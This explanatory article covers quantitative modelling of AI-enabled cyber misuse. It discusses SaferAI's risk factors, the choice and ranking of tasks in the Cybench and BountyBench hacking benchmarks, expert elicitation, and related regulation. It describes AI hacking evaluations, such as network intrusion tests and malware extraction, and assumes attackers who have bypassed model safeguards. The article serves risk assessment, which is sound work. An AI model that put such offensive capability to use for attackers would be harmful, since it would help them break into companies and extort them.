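# Estimating AI risk factors from benchmarks that do not measure them directly

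## What a risk model needs and what a benchmark reports

A quantitative risk model of AI misuse estimates how much harm people could do with the help of an AI system. To build one, an analyst needs to know how many people would attempt a certain kind of attack, how often each would try, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a success would do. Nobody has good data on any of these risk factors for attackers who use AI. Evaluators do have many benchmarks, each a fixed set of tasks on which they score AI systems in the same way. Analysts can try to estimate the risk factors from these scores, for example by using a score on a set of hacking problems to estimate the number of attacks, their chance of success and the damage they would do.

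The most developed attempt comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation that published three companion papers on the subject in December 2025. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets out the concepts. It separates a hazard, which is a source of risk, from a harm, which is the bad outcome. For example, an AI system that can write working malware is a hazard, and a clinic being unable to open its patient records is a harm. For the hazard to lead to that harm, somebody has to want to attack the clinic, get into its network, go unnoticed there and encrypt files that the clinic has not backed up.

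Large AI companies mostly assess hazards without estimating risk. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds and require particular safeguards when a test result exceeds one. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, object that a company that never estimates risk cannot tell how much its safeguards reduce it, or whether they are enough. The thresholds also don't account for who the attackers are or whom they attack. Touzet and colleagues treat a capability score as an input to a risk model, and hold that a release decision needs the model's output, which is a likelihood and an amount of harm.

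### Scenarios, factors and the risk formula

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six steps: choosing the scenarios, breaking each into quantities, estimating what those quantities would be without AI, picking the measurements to use as evidence about AI, asking experts what the measurements imply, and combining the answers.

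A risk scenario describes one path to harm by specifying who acts, against what target, and in what sequence of steps. The SaferAI team rates actors on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which runs from OC1 (amateur attempts by hobbyist hackers) to OC5 (top-priority operations by the most capable states). In one of the nine scenarios in the cyber report, an OC3 group breaks into a small company through a flaw in an internet-facing application, then demands money both to unlock the company's data and to refrain from publishing it. The lists of actors, targets and attack types in the methodology paper allow 560 combinations, far too many to model. The team kept scenarios that were realistic and historically common, and dropped any in which it expected AI to make a negligible difference. Because the remaining nine are cases where the team already expected AI to help, the average change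 across them does not estimate the change across all cyber crime.

Next the analysts break the scenario into risk factors, quantities that they can estimate one at a time. Murray and colleagues start from a common definition of risk as the product of three terms: how often somebody sets the sequence of events going, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much harm follows. For deliberate misuse they split the frequency in two, which gives:

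> expected annual harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The split distinguishes two ways AI could increase the number of attacks. It could bring in people who would otherwise have lacked the skill or incentive, or it could save existing attackers time, so that each of them tries more often.

Modelers have to choose how far to split a risk into smaller quantities. Narrow quantities are easier for an expert to think about, and they are closer to what benchmarks measure, since most benchmarks test narrow skills. But every split commits the model to particular routes of attack, and a real attacker may take one that nobody wrote down. An expert who estimates only whether a state-backed group would get into a network at all can allow for such routes without naming them. Experts who estimate small pieces may also each picture a different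 mechanism, and then the product of their estimates doesn't describe any coherent attack. The SaferAI team splits the probability of success further than its other quantities, into the separate steps of an attack, and assumes that the attacker must complete all of them.

The analysts estimate each factor at least twice. The baseline is its value when attackers get no useful help from AI. The uplift is the change from the baseline when attackers use an AI system of a stated capability. In the cyber report, the baseline figures come from past incident rates, case studies and expert review. "No useful help" means that the attackers' AI could not solve even the easiest benchmark task used in the estimate. To support this baseline, Murray and colleagues point out that in May 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a hacking benchmark. That score is low but not zero, so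 the baseline statistics may include some help from AI. The uplifted values depend on the strong assumption that every attacker in the scenario uses AI fully and has bypassed its safeguards.

### Which of the numbers could a benchmark reveal?

Suppose that 100 groups each attempt a certain kind of extortion four times a year, that 5% of attempts succeed, and that each success costs the victim $200,000. (These figures are invented.) That makes 400 attempts, 20 successes and an expected harm of $4 million a year.

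If AI raises the number of groups to 120, the attempts to six, the success rate to 7% and the damage to $220,000, the total rises to about $11.1 million. No factor has grown by more than half, but the total is nearly 2.8 times as large because the increases multiply (1.2 × 1.5 × 1.4 × 1.1). Errors multiply too. An analyst who puts the success rate at 10% when it is really 5% doubles the estimate of harm, however accurate the other three numbers are.

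Suppose also that a new AI system solves 24 of the 40 tasks in a hacking benchmark. What can the analyst infer from that result about the four numbers?

The benchmark score is very little help in estimating the number of groups, assumed here to be 100. How many people turn to extortion depends on what it pays, what else they could earn and how likely the police are to catch them. A capable system lowers the skill required, so the score is somewhat relevant, but there is no known rate for converting tasks solved into criminals recruited. The figure of four attempts a year depends on how long an attempt takes. If the system does in minutes what takes a person days, a group might try more often, unless hacking was never what limited it and its members spend most of their time negotiating ransoms and moving money. The $200,000 figure depends on the victim's turnover, backups and willingness to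 pay.

The remaining factor, the success rate, is the closest to what the benchmark tests, but the benchmark covers only part of it. Suppose the attack has five steps, and an attacker who reaches any step has a 55% chance of completing it. The chance of completing all five is then about 5%. If the benchmark tasks resemble one of those steps, and AI makes success at that step certain, the overall chance rises to about 9%. Whether it rises further depends on what the system can do at the other four steps and on whether defenders notice the intrusion and respond.

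So the analyst cannot read any of the four factors off a benchmark score. The factors depend on attackers, targets and defences together and are measured in groups, attempts per year, a share of real attacks or dollars, whereas the score is the share of set tasks that a model completes. The test also usually leaves out the person who would use the model in a real attack, along with that person's skill, patience and motive.

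An analyst who uses the score anyway is using it as a proxy for a quantity nobody has measured. Murray and colleagues call measurements that serve as indirect evidence for a factor "key risk indicators". They would have liked a direct function from capability to risk, but they judge the links too complex for one. Instead, they ask experts to estimate the factor from the indicator by judging what the success rate would be if a system could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.

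### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear engineers have long used expert judgement where they lacked data. By March 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission had recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident. The plan persuaded Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the commission, but he wondered whether they should dare to attempt such a study before they knew how, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Rasmussen's team drew fault trees, which start from the accident and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Where failure data ran short, the team used expert judgement. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the resulting report, WASH-1400, published in October 1975, as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment.

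The executive summary of Rasmussen's reactor safety study nearly discredited the study's method. According to the NRC historian's account, *The Reactor Safety Study*, the summary presented very low accident probabilities with an assurance that the thin data did not justify. A review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the methodology but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and the NRC disavowed the summary. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later, in 1979. It involved a small loss of coolant and operator error, both of which Rasmussen's team had identified as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown.

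One accident can support a list of likely causes but can't confirm a very small probability, so the episode is better evidence for the model's structure than for its numbers. Analysts nevertheless continued to use expert judgement. *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (Xing and Morrow, 2024), written for the NRC, describes it as often necessary when data are sparse or do not apply, or when an issue is too complex to model accurately.

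AI misuse fits that description, but the analogy with reactors is limited. Rasmussen could draw on a growing body of operating records, and engineers had designed the reactors part by part. Touzet and colleagues note that AI developers have no comparable blueprint of how their systems work inside. Attackers also adapt, unlike reactor parts. The SaferAI team's work is more careful than that executive summary. In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

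### What the EU Code asks for

Risk modelling has entered European regulation in a fairly loose form. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Commission released the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Code's objectives as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

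Developers who sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most advanced models, commit to writing risk scenarios, evaluating the model, modelling the risk with state-of-the-art methods that build on the scenarios, and estimating the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a qualitative score, such as "moderate" or "critical", or a probability distribution. To decide whether a risk is acceptable, developers must normally use tiers that they define in terms of model capabilities, and they may add risk estimates to these. They must justify the tiers and take their analysis of harm into account, but they could meet all these requirements and still base their thresholds on capabilities, as the older frameworks did.

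The chapter also requires evaluations to have external validity, meaning that their results are good enough to be "used as a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". This requirement covers the difference between how a model behaves in a test and how the same model behaves in use. It does not cover the number of attackers or the size of their victims' losses, although the chapter lists the "number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors" among the possible sources of risk.

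### Four kinds of evidence

The chapter lists benchmarks alongside two other ways of evaluating a model, red-teaming and human uplift studies, without ranking them. Developers must also track serious incidents. In red-teaming, experts try to get a system to produce particular harmful behaviours. An uplift study experimentally compares people's performance on a task with and without AI help. Incident reports document real events in which an AI system played a part. The comparison below follows the methodology paper by Murray and colleagues for cost and shelf life.

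| Evidence | Cost | Realism | Shelf life | Use for future systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Low, since the tests run automatically | Limited: set tasks, usually with no human attacker and no live defender | Fairly long, until the best systems solve nearly everything | Good, as long as hard tasks remain unsolved |
| Red-teaming | High | Moderate: skilled people probe the actual system | Short, since findings concern one system | Weak |
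| Uplift study | High | Fairly high: people do the work, though under study conditions | Short, for the same reason | Weak |
| Incident report | Little to collect, but few exist | Highest | Limited, as newer systems behave differently | Weak |

Benchmarks are the least realistic of these sources of evidence. An uplift study comes much closer to what the risk model needs, because it compares people who have AI with people who do not, which is nearly the definition of uplift. But its result covers only one system. By the time a team has recruited participants, run the experiment and written it up, developers have released newer systems, and a risk model that depended on the study would need a new study. Benchmarking a new system costs little, and once experts have said what each level of performance implies, an analyst can look up the corresponding factor values the same day.

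The other advantage of a benchmark is that its unsolved tasks help experts reason about systems that do not exist yet. Experts can imagine a system that solves those specific tasks, and the SaferAI team uses this to extend its estimates past the capabilities of 2025. Experts could also reason from an imagined uplift result, but someone would still have to run the expensive study on each new system to find out which of the imagined results had come true.

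How long the advantage lasts depends on how fast systems improve. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench tasks in May 2024, and the cyber report already gives 60% for Claude 4.5. Once the best systems solve nearly every task, a benchmark is saturated and can no longer separate them.

The case for starting from benchmarks is therefore mostly practical. Murray and colleagues call red-teaming and uplift studies the most comprehensive options, and they want risk models to include both, along with incident data, as more of these become available. For their first models, they settled for two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, using one or the other for every factor, including the number of attackers and the dollars lost.

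## Choosing a benchmark for each factor and ranking its tasks

Murray and colleagues chose Cybench and BountyBench from 24 benchmarks of hacking and security skill. Every later estimate depends on this choice, because the experts base each estimate on tasks from one of these two benchmarks.

### The selection criteria

In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues set three main requirements for a benchmark. It must not be saturated. Researchers must accept it as a good measure, which the team judges from citation counts and leaderboards. Its tasks must also resemble what the attacker does in the scenario, and experts in the field check this before anyone makes estimates.

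Three more requirements keep the estimation manageable, though the team says later work could relax them. First, the scoring must be fixed. The team excludes benchmarks in which another AI system grades the answers, because old and new results could not be compared if the grader changed. Second, the tasks must be realistic and substantial. An expert can think through five hacking problems and what they imply for a break-in to a company's network, but can't do the same for thousands of quiz questions. Third, the team must be able to rank the tasks by difficulty.

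Many of the rejected candidates consist of multiple-choice questions or rely on a language model for grading.

To some extent, these rules favour tasks that are easy to score over tasks that are relevant. A hacking task usually has a definite answer that a program can check, whereas a phishing email or a ransom negotiation has none. To grade those, a researcher has to try them on people or have a language model judge them, and the fixed-scoring rule forbids using a model as the judge. In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues concede that their two benchmarks meet every criterion except relevance to some steps, such as social engineering.

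The rejection of MHBench suggests that the rules can exclude a more relevant benchmark even when all the candidates test hacking. MHBench comes from a paper by Singer and colleagues on attacks that spread across many machines. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes tests from the same paper, in which a model has to break into a simulated network of 25 to 50 machines and steal critical data, and calls them the company's most realistic tests of autonomous hacking. The tests were far from saturated, since no model stole anything critical on five of the networks. A program can score them by counting the assets stolen, so neither multiple-choice questions nor AI grading seems to explain the rejection. The networks may have been hard to rank by difficulty, but attacking them seems closer to how an intruder moves through a company than the single-target tasks that make up most of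 Cybench.

Requiring that researchers accept a benchmark also has a drawback, because it favors public tasks over private ones, which are unlikely to collect many citations. Public tasks can end up in developers' training data, which raises a system's score without making the system better at hacking. The security company Irregular tests models on private challenges, and its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation* describes them as much harder than public ones and closer to real attacks. However, Irregular is describing its own product, and outsiders cannot easily check the claim.

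The rules still make sense for their purpose, because analysts could not reuse the experts' answers for new systems if the grader kept changing. The more serious problem is that the team used one of the two benchmarks even when neither suited the factor.

### The two benchmarks

Cybench consists of capture-the-flag tasks, exercises from hacking competitions. The organisers hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately insecure program, website or encrypted file, and a team scores by finding it. Its website describes 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions, covering cryptography, web security, forensics, exploitation (turning a flaw into a working attack) and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes a task in which the solver must extract malware from recorded network traffic,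 then decompile and decrypt it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 38 minutes, and Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need at least an hour.

BountyBench uses real flaws in real software. Many companies run bug bounty programmes, in which they pay outsiders who report security flaws, and the benchmark draws on flaws found that way. Its designers test a system in three modes: detecting the flaw, exploiting it and patching it. Murray and colleagues use the detection mode, which they consider the hardest and the most relevant to their scenarios. (Their main text counts 40 flaws, while their appendix ranks 47 tasks.)

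BountyBench is closer to a real break-in because nobody planted its flaws for contestants to find. But Cybench has a built-in measure of difficulty, the first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took to solve a task in the competition. BountyBench has no equally good measure, because the researchers found that even the size of the bounty does not always match the difficulty of the task.

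### Matching benchmarks to factors

For each factor, the analysts chose the benchmark with more tasks that resemble that factor. They generally chose Cybench for factors that involve cryptography or creative use of tools, and BountyBench for factors that involve exploiting flaws in working business systems. The table lists their choices for the scenario in which a criminal group extorts a small company. The names of the attack steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

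| Risk factor | Benchmark | The team's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access (getting into the network) | BountyBench | Has tasks on exploiting internet-facing applications |
| Execution (running malicious code) | BountyBench | Tasks take place in a realistic hacking environment |
| Privilege escalation (gaining administrator rights) | BountyBench | Has tasks aimed at exactly this |
| Lateral movement (spreading to other machines) | Cybench | Neither is ideal; a few Cybench tasks involve several servers |
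| Impact (encrypting the data) | Cybench | Has cryptography tasks |
| Extortion (getting the victim to pay) | Cybench | Neither is ideal; good encryption may help in negotiation |
| Number of actors | BountyBench | Closer to the early attack steps, which should correlate with the number of actors |
| Attempts per actor | BountyBench | Closer to the early attack steps, which should correlate with the number of attempts |
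| Recovery cost | Cybench | Encryption determines what it costs to recover the data |
| Ransom | Cybench | Probably little related to either; good encryption may help in negotiation |

The match between benchmark and factor is good for initial access and privilege escalation, where solving the tasks resembles carrying out the attack step. For the number of actors, the match depends on whether easier early steps attract more attackers, which is plausible, but the team has no data on it.

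The ransom is the weakest case. The team thinks its size may have nothing to do with AI capability, but still asks experts how it changes as a system solves harder Cybench tasks. Experts who see no connection can give the same figure at every level, but any who feel obliged to show a trend will add uplift to the model that is unsupported by the benchmark. The team could have avoided this by holding the ransom at its baseline.

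As a further compromise, all the factors assigned to a benchmark share the same few tasks from it. Murray and colleagues note in the methodology paper that it would be better to pick the most relevant tasks for each factor separately.

### From a score to a capability level

The team summarises a system by the hardest task it can solve, and calls this its capability level. An expert can read the description of that task and think about what else a system that solves it could do. A score of 48% on Cybench would not help the expert much, because they would have to guess which tasks the system had solved.

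Murray and colleagues say a system "can solve" a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten. They also ask the experts to assume that the system solves every easier task just as reliably and fails at most of the harder ones. Under these assumptions, the hardest task a system can solve shows roughly which other tasks in the benchmark it can and cannot solve.

An estimate for every rung would take far too long, so the team picks a sample. It takes tasks at fixed intervals along the difficulty ranking, then looks at the neighbours of each and swaps one in if it would bring in a skill that the sample lacks. For each benchmark this produced ten tasks, of which the human experts worked with only five. On Cybench, those five stand 3rd, 11th, 24th, 34th and 38th in a ranking of 42. (The Cybench paper has 40 tasks, but its code repository contains two more.)

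The top level is therefore slightly below the top of the benchmark. When Murray and colleagues estimate the risk from a system that "saturates" Cybench, they mean a system that solves every task up to one called Randsubware. Four tasks in the benchmark are harder than that.

### Ranking the tasks

Murray and colleagues order the Cybench tasks by first solve time, which is how long the fastest team took to solve each task. They point out that a task may take long because it is tedious rather than technically hard, and that the fastest team may not be typical. The times also come from four competitions with different entrants, so a task that took a strong field 40 minutes may be harder than one that took a weak field just as long.

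First solve time is a rough guide to how hard a task is for AI systems. According to figures Murray and colleagues take from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 99% of the tasks that took the fastest team under 21 minutes, 50% of those that took between 21 and 90 minutes, and 14% of the longer ones. But a measure that separates three broad groups may still rank individual tasks in the wrong order, and the ladder depends on ranking them correctly.

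BountyBench has no such times, so the team had language models rank its tasks. The version used for the cyber report has four rankings. The first uses a difficulty score that a model gives each task, and the second uses a model's estimate of how long a person would need for it. For the third, a model picks the easiest task from the full list, then the easiest of those left, and so on until none remain. For the fourth, it picks the hardest task each time instead.

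The team then merges the four rankings with a Borda count, a voting method in which each task earns points for its position in each list. The invented example below ranks four tasks from 1 (easiest) to 4 (hardest).

| Task | By difficulty score | By estimated human time | By picking the easiest | By picking the hardest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
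| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 15 |

The final order is A, B, C, D, although only one of the four lists has that order. The analysts discard the totals after sorting the tasks, so the ranking does not show that B and C are further apart than A and B.

A Borda count smooths out disagreements between the lists, but it cannot correct an error they share. All four lists come from language models reading descriptions of the tasks, so they may all rank a flaw too low if it sounds simple when described but is very hard to notice in a large codebase. To check the result, the team asked a cybersecurity expert to rank some of the tasks by hand. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues report a high correlation between expert rankings and the automated ones. This correlation shows that the two agree about difficulty, but it does not show which tasks AI systems actually fail.

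The methodology paper defines a task's difficulty by the success rate of a representative sample of AI systems. Success rates cannot rank most tasks on an unsaturated benchmark, which the method requires, because nearly every system fails those tasks and their rates are all close to zero. In BountyBench's detection mode, for example, the best system the team knew of had solved only five tasks. Somebody therefore has to judge which unsolved tasks are harder, even though ranking directly by success rate would seem better. The experts need these unsolved tasks for estimates about future systems.

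Irregular's SOLVE score is a more structured way to make that judgement. It rates a task from 0 to 10 on factors such as how complex the code is to analyse, how hard the flaw is to find and exploit, and how much expertise it takes. Anthropic used the score to group Irregular's private challenges and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had improved most on the medium and hard ones but still solved almost none of the expert ones. Tedious tasks should distort a score like this less than they distort first solve time, though the score still rests on judgement.

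### Placing real systems on the ladder

To use the experts' estimates, an analyst has to decide which level of the task ranking a real system has reached. This is not simple because systems do not solve tasks in order, and the appendix to the cyber report shows how much this matters.

Murray and colleagues' reference system for BountyBench was OpenAI's o3 model at its high-effort setting, running in the coding tool Codex. It solved five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. These ranks sum to 113. The team then adds up the ranks of all the tasks in order, starting with the easiest, and stops before the total exceeds 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 sum to 105, and adding the 15th would bring the total to 120, so they place the system at the 14th task, a file-writing flaw in the software library Paddle.

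This rule sensibly puts a system that solves exactly the easiest n tasks at rung n. When a system solves tasks out of order, the rule gives a lot of credit for hard ones, so a system that solved only the hardest of the 47 would land on rung 9. The experts' estimates for rung 14, where the rule puts o3, describe a system that reliably solves all of the 14 easiest tasks. o3 solved two of them, plus three that should have been much harder. It also had three attempts at each task, so the result does not establish that it would succeed nine times in ten. Murray and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

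The five solved tasks provide a small test of the ranking. If the ranking reflected how hard tasks are for AI systems, the solved ones should cluster near the easy end. Their average rank is about 23, close to the 24 expected for five tasks drawn at random from the 47. Five results are too few to reject the ranking, but they provide no evidence that it works.

The human experts had not estimated the Paddle task, so the team used the next lower task they had estimated. It chose a flaw in the chat application LibreChat, which the text of the appendix ranks 13th. But the appendix's list of the tasks that experts saw ranks the LibreChat flaw 16th, above rung 14. If the list is correct, the team's rule leads to the task ranked 3rd, the lowest of the human experts' five rungs, and the human-based estimate of what current systems add is one level too high on every factor tied to BountyBench.

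#### Why Claude Sonnet 4.5 has several Cybench scores

The cyber report gives two Cybench scores, 60% for "Claude 4.5" in one place and 55% for "Claude Sonnet 4.5" in another. According to the appendix, the 55% comes from Anthropic's run of 37 tasks, of which Sonnet solved about 20. Murray and colleagues assume that it would have failed the other five of the full 42 tasks, so they reduce the score to 48%.

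Murray and colleagues do not explain how they got the 60%. It may come from a different number of attempts. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the same 37 tasks when it had ten tries at each.

The difference is large enough to affect the estimates. At 48%, Sonnet is credited with the 20 easiest of the 42 tasks. At 60% of the full set it would have 25, enough to pass a task called Partial Tenacity, which is 24th in the ranking and the next rung up for human and simulated experts alike. (Simulated experts are language models that the team prompts to give estimates in the role of a human expert.)

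Anthropic does not publish which tasks Sonnet solved, so the team could not add up ranks as it had for BountyBench. Murray and colleagues tried three other ways of placing it:

- They took the overall score of 48% and assumed that Sonnet solves the easiest 48% of tasks. That leads to the 20th task, with a first solve time of 45 minutes.
- They counted only the group of easy tasks, which Sonnet solves about 99% of the time. The hardest task in that group for which they had expert estimates was Primary Knowledge, at 11 minutes.
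- They counted the easy group plus the easier half of the medium group, because Sonnet solves about 50% of medium tasks. That leads to the 20th task again.

The paper calls the results almost perfectly consistent. That is true for the human experts, since all three results lead to Primary Knowledge, but one reason is that the human experts' rungs are so far apart. The next rung up is Partial Tenacity, so a system credited with 11 tasks receives the same estimates as one credited with 23.

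The simulated experts also had an intermediate task, Labyrinth Linguist, at 43 minutes. With this task included, counting only the easy group still gives Primary Knowledge, while the other two methods give Labyrinth Linguist. The team used Labyrinth Linguist, but only counting the easy group satisfies the rule of nine successes in ten. Human experts estimated the uplift for just one of the nine scenarios, so the more generous placement affects most of the results.

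Whether it is too generous depends on what the attacker is doing. Someone trying to crack a stolen file can run the system until it succeeds, and Anthropic argues that repeated runs give a better picture of a motivated attacker. Even the score after ten attempts may be right in this case. Inside a company's network, each failure risks setting off an alarm, so reliability on the first try matters much more. A single rung per system can't represent both situations.

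The placements also become outdated quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 later solved every Cybench task that Anthropic gave it, according to an unofficial summary page titled *Cybench*.

### Why each factor depends on one benchmark

Using more than one benchmark for a factor multiplies the number of estimates an expert has to make. For lateral movement, neither Cybench nor BountyBench is ideal, so it would be natural to use both. An expert would make five estimates using one benchmark with five levels, but 25 using two, because each combination of levels, such as level 2 on Cybench with level 4 on BountyBench, needs its own estimate. A third benchmark with five levels would raise the total to 125.

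The small-company extortion scenario has ten factors to estimate, so each expert already provides 50 estimates per round, each with a range and an explanation. Using both benchmarks for every factor would raise that to 250. Murray and colleagues say that the existing process can take up to a month of part-time work for a single scenario.

Some of the 25 combinations could be dropped, since a system is unlikely to be at the top of one hacking benchmark and at the bottom of the other. The team mentions this option but for now relies on splitting factors into pieces small enough for one benchmark to cover. Splitting helps little with the ransom or the number of actors, because neither can be broken down into hacking skills.

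Another consequence is that the levels on the two benchmarks are not equivalent. In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues found that the human experts' estimates rose more steeply from the easiest to the hardest task on BountyBench than on Cybench. BountyBench may be more relevant to its factors, or its five tasks may span a wider range of difficulty. It is hard to tell which explanation is right without a common scale.

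### One scale for many benchmarks

Latent-variable models provide such a scale. In these models, a system's results on many benchmarks all reflect an underlying ability that nobody observes directly but that a statistician can infer from the results. Educational testers use a similar method to compare pupils who sat different exams. Murray and colleagues name these models as a direction for their future work.

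Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a simple version at the research organisation Epoch AI, together with researchers at Google DeepMind, which funded the work. They give every AI system a capability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

> score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope says how quickly scores rise as capability increases. It is steep when the tasks in a benchmark are all about equally hard, and shallow when they range from easy to very hard.

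Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 2.65 for GPT-5 at its high setting and 1.77 for GPT-4o. For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts scores of about 79% for GPT-5 and 22% for GPT-4o if σ is the standard logistic curve.

In practice, the scores are known, and the capabilities, difficulties and slopes have to be estimated from them. The data consist of 1,324 scores for 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible combinations are missing. Systems with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other systems. If one system has taken only an easy benchmark and another only a hard one, the scores of a third system that took both show how much harder the second benchmark is, which makes the first two systems comparable. Ho and colleagues left out systems with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because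 these contribute little overlap. A computer then searches for the values that bring predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones, which takes a few seconds.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Predictions stay the same if we add the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

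#### How well does a single number work?

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot really capture what an AI system can do. They use one because it is the simplest approach and fits fairly well. On average, their model accounts for 71% of the variation in scores for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40.

They also checked the capability scale against a separate measure, the length of the tasks a system can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. They fitted the relation on about 60% of the systems that had both measures and tested it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data to compare. Capability at the frontier was rising by about 0.55 units a year, which under this relation means that task length was growing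 more than sevenfold each year.

Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies train for different strengths. This is a limitation for a risk model, because a system that is unusually good at code may be more useful to a hacker than we would predict from its general capability.

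The scale is also least reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks. When almost every system scores near zero, the data lie on the flat part of the curve, where a large change in difficulty barely affects the predicted score. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks. The SaferAI team has the same problem when it tries to rank BountyBench tasks that no system has solved.

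#### What it would change in a risk model

With a capability scale, an expert could estimate a factor at five values of C instead of 25 combinations of levels. Analysts could place a new system on the scale using whichever benchmarks its developer had reported. When Cybench saturated, they could switch to harder benchmarks without asking the experts to redo their estimates.

A version fitted to single tasks would also deal better with systems that solve tasks out of order. The formula would then give the probability that a system solves a task, and "more than nine times out of ten" would mean that C exceeds the task's difficulty by at least 2.2 divided by the slope. A system that solved the 41st task and failed the 2nd would be unlikely but still consistent with the formula. If many systems did the same, the fitted difficulties would change and the two tasks would swap places. The fitted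 difficulties would replace both the summed ranks and the language models' rankings, at least for tasks that some systems have solved.

But an expert cannot picture a system with a capability of 2.9. The hardest-task rule gives people something definite to think about, and a capability scale would need descriptions of tasks at each level to do the same. A general scale built mostly from tests of mathematics, language and programming could also miss the specialised skill that an attacker needs. Analysts could add a second number for hacking ability, but if the factor depended on both numbers, five levels of each would again make 25 combinations.

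## Asking experts what a benchmark result implies

To get from a ranked list of tasks to numbers for a risk factor, the analysts ask experts a question. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues phrase it roughly like this: if this is the most advanced task the model can solve, and attackers in the scenario can use the model, what is the value of the factor? For one step of an attack, an expert might estimate how likely a criminal group is to write working malware with the help of such a model. The expert then answers the same question for each harder task, so five tasks give five points on a curve relating capability to risk.

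### A conditional estimate about a hypothetical system

When the factor is the success rate of a step, the expert estimates

> f(k) = the average success rate, if attackers have full use of a system whose hardest solvable task is k

The expert does not have to judge whether such a system will exist or how many attackers will get access to it. If access is limited, the analyst has to correct for that afterwards. Suppose that groups succeed 25% of the time without AI and 50% of the time with it, and that only half of them get past the developer's safeguards. The overall success rate is then 37.5%, not the expert's estimate of 50%. The SaferAI team assumes that every attacker has full access, so it makes no such correction.

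The success rate is an average over many attempts, by attackers of varying skill against targets with varying defences. An expert's uncertainty range should express doubt about that average. An expert who is sure the average is close to 40% should therefore give a narrow range, even if some attempts are hopeless and others almost certain to work.

An expert has to infer the system's general capability from its result on the benchmark task, and then infer the risk factor from that capability. To estimate a probability, experts consider which defences the system would help to overcome and which would hold however capable it was. To estimate the harm, they consider how the system's help throughout the attack might affect, for example, the size of the ransom.

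In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues call this mapping a type of forecasting. It requires similar skills, but unlike election forecasters, these experts may never find out whether they were right. Real systems solve tasks out of order, so none may ever match the stated limit exactly. Even if one did, the estimate would be hard to check because nobody counts the criminals who try to write malware and fail.

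The condition also leaves much of the world unspecified. By the time a system can solve the hardest tasks, defenders will probably be using it too. Unless the scenario specifies the defences, one expert may assume today's and another much better ones, and their estimates will differ even if they agree about what the system can do.

### The IDEA protocol

The SaferAI team collects the estimates using the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"), a variant of the Delphi method. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) characterises the Delphi method by repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction between experts. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues write in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* that IDEA grew out of requests from the Australian government for better decisions on biosecurity. Researchers later tested the whole protocol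 in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011.

Each expert first studies the questions and answers them alone. The experts then see one another's answers and discuss them with a facilitator, who asks what could make the true value higher or lower than most of them think. They do not have to agree, since the discussion is meant to share evidence and clear up differences in how they read the questions. Each expert then answers again in private, and the analysts combine the second answers mathematically.

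For each factor at each capability level, the SaferAI team asks four questions in this order:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible value?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible value?
3. Realistically, what is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Experts give the extremes first because people who start with a best guess tend to set their limits close to it. Starting with the extremes makes them consider how the value could turn out very low or very high. The words "realistically" and "plausible" discourage useless answers, such as a range from 0% to 100%. Confidence starts at 50% because a lower figure would mean that the expert thinks the truth probably lies outside their own range, which people rarely believe.

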